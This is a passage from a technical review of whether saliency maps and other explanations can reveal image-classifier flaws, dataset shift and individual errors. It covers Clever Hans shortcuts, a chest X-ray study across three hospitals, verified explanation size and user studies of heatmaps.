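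Robust overfitting would then test premise 3 directly. An adversarially trained network can lose eight points of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and more than twenty on ImageNet, between its best checkpoint and its last. If its gradients remained just as recognisable, their appearance would be a poor guide to the network's robustness. Batch normalization allows a similar test under standard training. If gradients became clearer late in training only in the networks without batch normalization, that would support a link with robustness. If they became just as clear in the networks with it, which never gained robustness, something else about long training would have to explain the change.

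## Can explanations show that a classifier is unreliable?

If the four premises were true, a recognisable explanation would suggest that the classifier is reliable, and an odd one would be a warning. This warning would be most valuable where nobody has the true labels. A developer could use it to find a flaw in a whole model, such as reliance on a shortcut. A hospital could use it to notice that its X-rays have become unlike the training data, and a doctor could use it to spot a single wrong prediction. A method may be good for one of these purposes and useless for another, so each purpose needs its own evidence.

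### Finding a flaw in a whole model

Researchers often call reliance on a shortcut "Clever Hans" behaviour. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Hans was a horse that seemed to understand human language but was reading his questioners' faces, and he could not answer when he couldn't see them.

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) compared a neural network with an older kind of image classifier on PASCAL VOC 2007, a collection of 9,963 photographs. Both were highly accurate on horses. The paper explained their predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, which divides a class score among the pixels so that the shares add up to the score. On some horse pictures, the resulting maps highlighted the horse and rider for the network, but for the older classifier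 they highlighted the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed that about a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

The researchers then edited the pictures. Removing the tag greatly weakened the older classifier's "horse" prediction but hardly affected the network's. Pasting the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari changed the older classifier's prediction from "car" to "horse". These edits confirmed that the older classifier relied on the tag, which the map had highlighted.

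The neural network also had a shortcut, which was harder to find. The network accepted only square pictures, so the researchers had padded the edges of the others. Aeroplane photographs usually have plain blue sky at the edges, and the network had learned to treat the padding pattern this produced as a sign of an aeroplane. The team had inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing the shortcut. They found it only with a method that automatically sorts the maps into groups, so that a person can examine a few typical patterns instead of thousands of maps.

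Recognising a shortcut is easier for someone who already suspects it. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020) found that some saliency methods can reveal a model's reliance on a shortcut, but the shortcut was known in advance. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanations help when the shortcut is unknown. They planted three kinds of shortcut (a small tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. In the hand X-rays, for example, a hospital's tag appeared only on pictures of children who had not reached puberty.

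To check whether a network had learned a shortcut, they added the shortcut to pictures that the network had assigned to other classes, and counted how many switched to the shortcut's class. They called a network flawed if more than 85% switched, and normal if fewer than 10% switched for every shortcut. They then used structural similarity to make three comparisons between saliency maps.

- **Known shortcut.** They compared the flawed network's map of a picture containing the shortcut with an ideal map that marks only the shortcut.
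- **Unknown shortcut.** They compared the flawed and normal networks' maps of pictures without the shortcut. If the maps look alike, they give no warning.
- **False alarm.** They compared the two networks' maps of pictures with the shortcut. If these look alike, the method may raise an alarm about a normal network.

When the researchers knew which shortcut to look for, saliency maps revealed tags and stripes but were less effective for the blur. No method reliably distinguished flawed networks from normal ones when the researchers didn't know the shortcut. The maps also marked the shortcut for networks that didn't use it.

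Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people how likely they were to recommend dog-breed classifiers, after warning only some of them about possible shortcuts. Participants saw the predictions alone or with one of three kinds of explanation: SmoothGrad maps, the most influential training pictures, or a score for how much the network relied on a named concept, such as stripes. None of the explanations helped people who had not been warned. Only the concept scores helped those who had been warned, and only when the shortcut was visible.

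The comparison for unknown shortcuts is a severe test, because a flawed network has no tag to respond to in a picture without one, so a normal-looking map may be accurate. A developer who looks through many training pictures would also see some with the tag, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did. The participants' failure is harder to dismiss. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) compares explanations of models with and without a shortcut, and argues from this that some explanations may still be effective for detecting unknown shortcuts. Such a comparison can show that explanations contain useful information, but a developer usually has no clean copy of the model to compare.

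A saliency map can also look right when the network is unreliable. *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) studied training methods that use experts' outlines of the important features. These methods improved performance on data that differed from the training data, but the improvement was not strongly related to how far the saliency maps moved towards the outlined features. The researchers suggest that the cause of poor generalization may not always be in a specific part of the image. Adebayo and colleagues cite a possible example, a network that relied on the type of scanner to detect hip fractures. If the scanner changes the texture of the whole X-ray, a map could highlight the hip while the network responds to the scanner.

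Jia, Frank and colleagues, in *Studying and Exploiting the Relationship Between Model Accuracy and Explanation Quality*, are more optimistic about using maps to choose between models. They compared seven networks on photographs of 200 bird species, scoring each network by how well its maps separated pixels inside a box around the bird from pixels outside it. This score's correlation with accuracy ranged from 0.52 to 0.75 across the four explanation methods. With only seven networks, a correlation must exceed about 0.75 to be statistically significant. Much of the correlation may come from AlexNet, which was by far the least accurate network and whose maps were close to random under three of the four methods.

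The same researchers used a weighted average of accuracy and map quality to decide which network checkpoint to keep. They report that they consistently chose better networks this way than by accuracy alone, and they recommend the method especially when there are few pictures for validation. This is plausible because an expert's marks on a picture provide more information than its label. But the method needs even more help from experts than ordinary testing does, so it can't replace missing labels.

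### Noticing that the data have changed

In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested both of the other uses. They trained a convolutional network, DenseNet-121, and a vision transformer, ViT-B/16, on chest X-rays from the NIH Clinical Center in the United States. They then ran both networks on 21,834 other X-rays from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi. Each network checked each X-ray for up to 12 findings, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. It made one decision for each finding on each X-ray, or 303,768 in total.

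A warning system has to work without a radiologist's marks, so the researchers measured something that a computer can calculate for any X-ray. A separate program outlined the lungs and heart, and they enlarged this outline slightly to cover the whole chest region, $R$. The *anatomical enrichment* of a saliency map is

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the map's total weight inside } R}{\text{share of the picture that } R \text{ covers}}.$$

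If the chest fills half the picture and contains 80% of the map's weight, $E$ is 1.6. A map spread evenly over the picture has an $E$ of 1. Dividing by the size of the region adjusts for differences in how hospitals frame the chest.

The researchers stated three hypotheses in advance:

1. At a new hospital, explanations of the same finding are less concentrated on the chest.
2. When a network wrongly reports a finding, its explanation is less concentrated on the chest than when it is right.
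3. Adding enrichment to the network's confidence makes errors at new hospitals easier to detect.

The first hypothesis, about changes in the data, held for DenseNet within individual findings. Grad-CAM maps became less concentrated for five of the six findings tested at Stanford and four of the ten tested in Hanoi, and more concentrated for none. But the average over all findings hardly changed, because the new hospitals had a different mix of findings. A monitor that tracked only this average would have missed the shift. For the transformer, the average rose at Stanford, and in Hanoi the figures rose for some findings and fell for others.

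The direction of the shift did not predict performance well. DenseNet's maps became less concentrated for several findings at both new sites, but its ability to rank patients with a finding above those without it fell slightly at Stanford and improved in Hanoi. Some of that improvement probably comes from better labels, because five radiologists agreed on each label in Hanoi, while a program extracted the NIH labels from written reports.

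The most serious failure at Stanford was in detecting edema (fluid in the lungs). DenseNet detected 42% of cases at the training hospital but fewer than 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford patients fairly well, so the main fault was the threshold for reporting edema, which staff could correct using a local sample of labelled X-rays. The failure had little to do with where the networks' evidence lay in the images.

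Explanations can therefore help a hospital notice a change, but they can't show whether the change is harmful. Chapagai and colleagues also did not test whether explanations reveal a change sooner than simpler statistics, such as the distribution of a network's scores. Looking at individual maps may be even less reliable. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* found cases in which a network's maps for unfamiliar kinds of pictures looked much like the maps from a network trained on such pictures.

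### Flagging a single wrong prediction

The other two hypotheses concern *failure detection*, which means ranking individual predictions by how likely they are to be wrong. Chapagai and colleagues focused on positive reports, which they call flags. Between 47% and 66% of the flags were wrong, depending on the network and site, so a good warning of errors would have been useful.

They measured warnings by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). Here, AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct flag scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

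The main alternative to enrichment was the *decision margin*, which is how far the network's score is above the threshold for reporting a finding. The researchers also built a combined confidence score from the margin and the agreement between the network's predictions for an X-ray and its mirror image. They fitted this score, with and without enrichment, on half of the NIH test patients and then applied it unchanged elsewhere. The table gives the AUROC for Grad-CAM enrichment and the confidence scores.

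| Network and site | Enrichment alone | Margin alone | Combined confidence | Confidence plus enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, NIH | 0.484 | 0.646 | 0.646 | 0.648 |
| DenseNet, Stanford | 0.487 | 0.607 | 0.625 | 0.616 |
| DenseNet, Hanoi | 0.618 | 0.685 | 0.669 | 0.646 |
| Transformer, NIH | 0.524 | 0.660 | 0.661 | 0.661 |
| Transformer, Stanford | 0.536 | 0.656 | 0.664 | 0.668 |
| Transformer, Hanoi | 0.522 | 0.681 | 0.676 | 0.678 |

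At the training hospital, enrichment was little better than chance for either network. It was clearly informative only for DenseNet in Hanoi, where the margin was still more informative. Adding enrichment to confidence made almost no difference in most cases, and the confidence intervals rule out a gain above 0.011 at any site.

Adding enrichment made DenseNet's warnings worse in Hanoi. At the training hospital, among flags with similar confidence, those with higher enrichment were slightly more often wrong, so the fitted formula gave enrichment a negative weight. In Hanoi, flags with higher enrichment were more often right, but the formula still scored them as less reliable. LIME and SHAP maps showed a similar change between the two sites, so the change was not specific to Grad-CAM. When the researchers refitted the formula with Hanoi labels, the weight became positive, but the AUROC rose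 by only 0.009, which was not distinguishable from zero.

The mix of findings probably explains much of the reversal. In Hanoi, DenseNet flagged a finding called infiltration on 195 X-rays, but only 58 X-rays there showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. Their maps had a median enrichment of only 1.33. DenseNet flagged an enlarged heart on 179 X-rays, and 309 showed one, so most of those flags could have been right. Their maps had a median enrichment of 1.94. Across all findings, high enrichment would then go with correct flags simply because enrichment is higher for enlarged hearts than for infiltration. Within single findings, the median AUROC of enrichment was only 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

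In Hanoi, 56.6% of DenseNet's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the largest margins reduced this to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the highest enrichment reduced it only to 50.3%. At NIH, selecting by enrichment gave a slightly higher error rate than keeping every flag.

Enrichment did somewhat better with missed findings. DenseNet's maps for findings it missed were more concentrated on the chest than its maps for correct negatives, probably because the evidence was strong but just below the threshold. The margin already captured most of this information. With labels from the new hospital, adding enrichment still raised the AUROC for missed findings by 0.02 to 0.05 in three of the four cases outside NIH, but the formula had to be fitted again at each site.

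Enrichment is a crude summary of a map. On average, at least 96% of the area that radiologists marked lay inside the chest region, so a map that highlights the wrong part of the lung can score as high as one that highlights the disease. The maps often missed the disease. On 520 findings from Stanford, the brightest point of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the radiologists' outline 57.5% of the time for DenseNet and 38.1% for the transformer, compared with 88.8% for points chosen by other radiologists. The study therefore leaves open whether a finer measure could detect errors. But a measure based on radiologists' outlines could not serve as a warning, because nobody has those outlines for a new patient.

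### Why a class activation map is not a second opinion

For DenseNet, the map and the prediction come from the same numbers. The network's last layers produce a grid of $H \times W$ positions with many channels. *Global average pooling* averages each channel over the grid, and the class score is a weighted sum of these averages. If $A_k(u,v)$ is the activation of channel $k$ at position $(u,v)$, the score for class $c$ is

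$$z_c = \sum_k w_{kc}\left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)\right) + b_c,$$

where $w_{kc}$ is a weight and $b_c$ is the bias. The *class activation map* uses the same weights but skips the averaging:

$$M_c(u,v) = \sum_k w_{kc}A_k(u,v).$$

Averaging the map over all positions and changing the order of the sums gives

$$\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}M_c(u,v) = z_c - b_c.$$

The average of the map is the class score minus the bias. If a map has four positions with values 5, 3, 1 and −1, the average is 2, so with a bias of −1 the class score is 1. A map that is brighter overall therefore only indicates a higher score. The map shows the same evidence that produced the score, so a doctor who takes a strong map as extra support for a confident prediction is counting that evidence twice. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM gives the class activation map with negative values set to zero, up to a constant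 factor.

The score determines the map's average, but not where its bright parts are. If the four values swapped places, the score would still be 1. Enrichment depends only on location, so doubling the whole map leaves it unchanged. Among flags, it was almost uncorrelated with the margin, so it could have added new information, but it didn't. Chapagai and colleagues suggest this is because a confident false report also comes from strong evidence for the disease, and that evidence lies in the chest, as in a true report. Enrichment was no more useful in the transformer, which has no global average pooling, so the result does not depend on the link between the score and the map's average.

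### Explanation size

The best contrary evidence comes from a different kind of explanation. *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines an explanation as a set of pixels that guarantees the prediction. If those pixels stay fixed, changing each of the others by up to $\varepsilon$ cannot alter the prediction. The set must also be minimal, meaning that the guarantee would fail if any one of its pixels could change by up to $\varepsilon$ too. A verification program proves both properties. The *explanation size* is the number of pixels in the set.

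For example, in the three-pixel classifier, changing all three pixels of the cat picture by 0.1 can flip its label. If the first pixel stays fixed, changing the other two can lower the score of 0.4 by at most 0.3, so the explanation is the first pixel alone and has size 1. A picture with a score of 0.8 would need no fixed pixels, because changing all three can lower the score by at most 0.7. With a score of 0.05, all three pixels would have to stay fixed, because changing the third pixel alone can lower the score by 0.1. A larger explanation therefore means that the picture is closer to the decision boundary.

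On handwritten digits, a small network's explanations averaged 177 of the image's 784 pixels for correct predictions and 399 for incorrect ones. To test whether explanation size could warn of errors, Wu and colleagues took 500 correct and 500 incorrect predictions on digits and the same number on traffic signs. On both, explanation size detected errors about as well as the network's highest class probability. A simple classifier that used both measures identified errors with 82% accuracy on digits and 73% on traffic signs, where guessing would give 50%. They did not report the classifier's accuracy with the probability alone, so it isn't clear how much explanation size adds.

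Using equal numbers of correct and incorrect predictions also makes the task look easier than it would be in practice. Suppose a network is right on 94% of digits and the detector is right 82% of the time on both kinds of prediction. Out of 1,000 predictions, the detector would catch about 49 of the 60 errors but raise about 169 false alarms, so fewer than one in four alarms would point to a real error.

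Explanation size also changes when inputs are altered. For the same network, correct predictions on attacked digits had explanations averaging 466 pixels, compared with 399 for errors on ordinary digits. A large explanation can therefore mean an attack, an error or both. Wu and colleagues also gave a digit classifier grey versions of traffic signs and CIFAR-10 photographs, and used explanation size to separate them from digits. The AUROC was 0.98 for traffic signs and 0.93 for photographs, both higher than when they used the highest class probability. But traffic signs differ from handwritten digits much more than X-rays from one hospital differ from those from another, so explanation size may not detect a change of hospital as well.

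These results link robustness to reliability for single predictions, since explanation size measures how easily small changes could flip the label. They don't support the idea that people can spot errors by looking at a map, because size doesn't depend on where the pixels are. The results also come from very small networks, including one with two hidden layers of ten units. Wu and colleagues computed explanations for CIFAR-10 too, but did not test whether explanation size could detect errors on that dataset. Even with their faster methods, one explanation took an average of 28 seconds for the smallest digit network and about six minutes for the CIFAR-10 convolutional network.

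### Other warnings on harder data

An *attribution-based confidence score* uses an explanation to estimate how likely a prediction is to be right. The chest X-ray study is the hardest test of such scores so far, and the result was negative. Chapagai and colleagues also cite work on a single chest X-ray dataset that combined explanation quality with confidence to decide which cases to pass to a person, with only marginal gains reported. They also mention GAIA, which detects unfamiliar inputs by looking for abnormal gradient attributions. Detecting unfamiliar inputs is easier than detecting wrong predictions, because a network can be right about an unusual image and wrong about an ordinary one.

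A second model may provide a better warning. In *DECIDER*, Subramanyam, Thopalli and colleagues (2024) tested failure detection on harder pictures, including birds on misleading backgrounds and sketches of ImageNet objects. They asked the language model GPT-3 to list visible attributes of each class, such as whiskers for a cat, and trained a second network to match pictures to these descriptions using CLIP's image and text representations. If the two networks disagree about a picture, the method warns of a likely error. For example, the original network may classify a bird as a water bird because it is standing by a lake, while the second network, using the bird's own attributes, classifies it as a land bird.

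Subramanyam and colleagues report that this detected failures better than the confidence scores they tried. Their method also produces an explanation, by finding which attributes would make the second network agree with the first, but the warning comes from the disagreement between the networks. The second network can supply information that the first lacks, which a saliency map can't do because it comes from the network whose prediction is in doubt.

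### Whether heatmaps help people catch errors

A person may notice something in a map that a confidence score doesn't show. *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) tested this with 320 people, who saw photographs labelled by a ResNet-34 and judged whether each label was right. Everyone saw the network's confidence. Some people also saw a heatmap from Grad-CAM or from Extremal Perturbation, which searches for the pixels that best support the prediction. Others saw a map from a separate program that highlights the main object in any picture without using the classifier. The last group saw the three most similar training pictures of the predicted class.

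The table gives the average accuracy of people's judgments. A third of the pictures had correct labels, a third had ordinary errors, and a third were adversarial examples.

| Shown in addition to confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three similar pictures | 76.1% | 57.2% |

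On ImageNet, the three kinds of heatmap did not differ significantly, and showing people similar pictures worked better than Grad-CAM. On dog breeds, both Extremal Perturbation and showing similar pictures made people significantly less accurate. Someone who rejected every label would have been right about two thirds of the time, more often than any group was on the dogs. On attacked dog pictures, explanations tended to make people accept wrong labels. Heatmaps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body without showing which feature distinguished the breed.

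Heatmaps look more useful when the results are weighted to match the ordinary mix of ImageNet pictures, without attacks. Using only a confidence cut-off to decide whether to accept a label was then right 80.8% of the time. People who saw only the confidence were right 84.8% of the time, and people with heatmaps scored about 2 to 4 percentage points higher. But the maps of the main object gave similar gains, even though they contain no information about the classifier. The benefit may come mostly from directing people's attention to the object.

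The study also compared how well the Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation maps located the object with how accurately people judged the same pictures. The correlations were at most 0.22, and most were close to zero. A map that scores well on human alignment may therefore be no better at helping people catch errors than one that scores poorly. A small follow-up with 11 researchers experienced in machine learning found the same ranking. Those who saw similar pictures were right 76.7% of the time, and those who saw Grad-CAM maps were right 68.0% of the time.

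People can also find a map convincing when the prediction is wrong. In *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021) gave participants animal photographs that a classifier had mislabelled, each with one map for the true class and one for the predicted class. Participants rated whether the maps justified the mistake, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The average ratings for nine explanation methods were between 3.1 and 3.4, slightly towards agreement. In another task, participants tried to pick the map for the true class from four maps of the same picture. They succeeded 43.9% of the time with Grad-CAM and 22.2% with integrated gradients, compared with 25% for guessing. Each survey had only 20 to 25 responses, so the ranking of methods is uncertain.

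Doctors know more about X-rays than most people know about dog breeds, so heatmaps might help them more. Chapagai and colleagues did not test this, but they cite a randomized study of clinicians in which explanations did not offset the harm from a systematically biased model.

### What a fair test needs

A test of whether explanations can warn that a classifier is unreliable should compare them with the network's own confidence, which takes almost no computation. Without this baseline, a score based on the explanations would look useful even if it only repeated the confidence. If people take part, some of them should see a map unrelated to the classifier, as in the study by Nguyen and colleagues. This separates the effect of the information in the explanation from the effect of seeing any map at all.

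The test should also include new sites. A rule based on DenseNet's enrichment looked harmless at the training hospital, and only the data from Hanoi showed that it could make warnings worse. Results should be given separately for each finding, because a change in the mix of findings can make a useless score look informative.

Researchers must fix the rule for raising an alarm before they see the true labels, since a hospital would not have those labels when it needed the warning. For the same reason, participants in tests of planted shortcuts must not know what the researchers planted. Refitting a rule with local labels is still worth trying, but researchers should compare it with other uses of the same labels, such as correcting the thresholds.

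Chapagai and colleagues met most of these conditions, but they used standard training. Adversarial training can make gradient maps of medical images clearer, as it often did for skin lesions. Repeating the chest X-ray study with adversarially trained networks would test whether those clearer maps are better at revealing errors. The baseline would have to be each network's own confidence, because adversarial training changes confidence as well as the maps.
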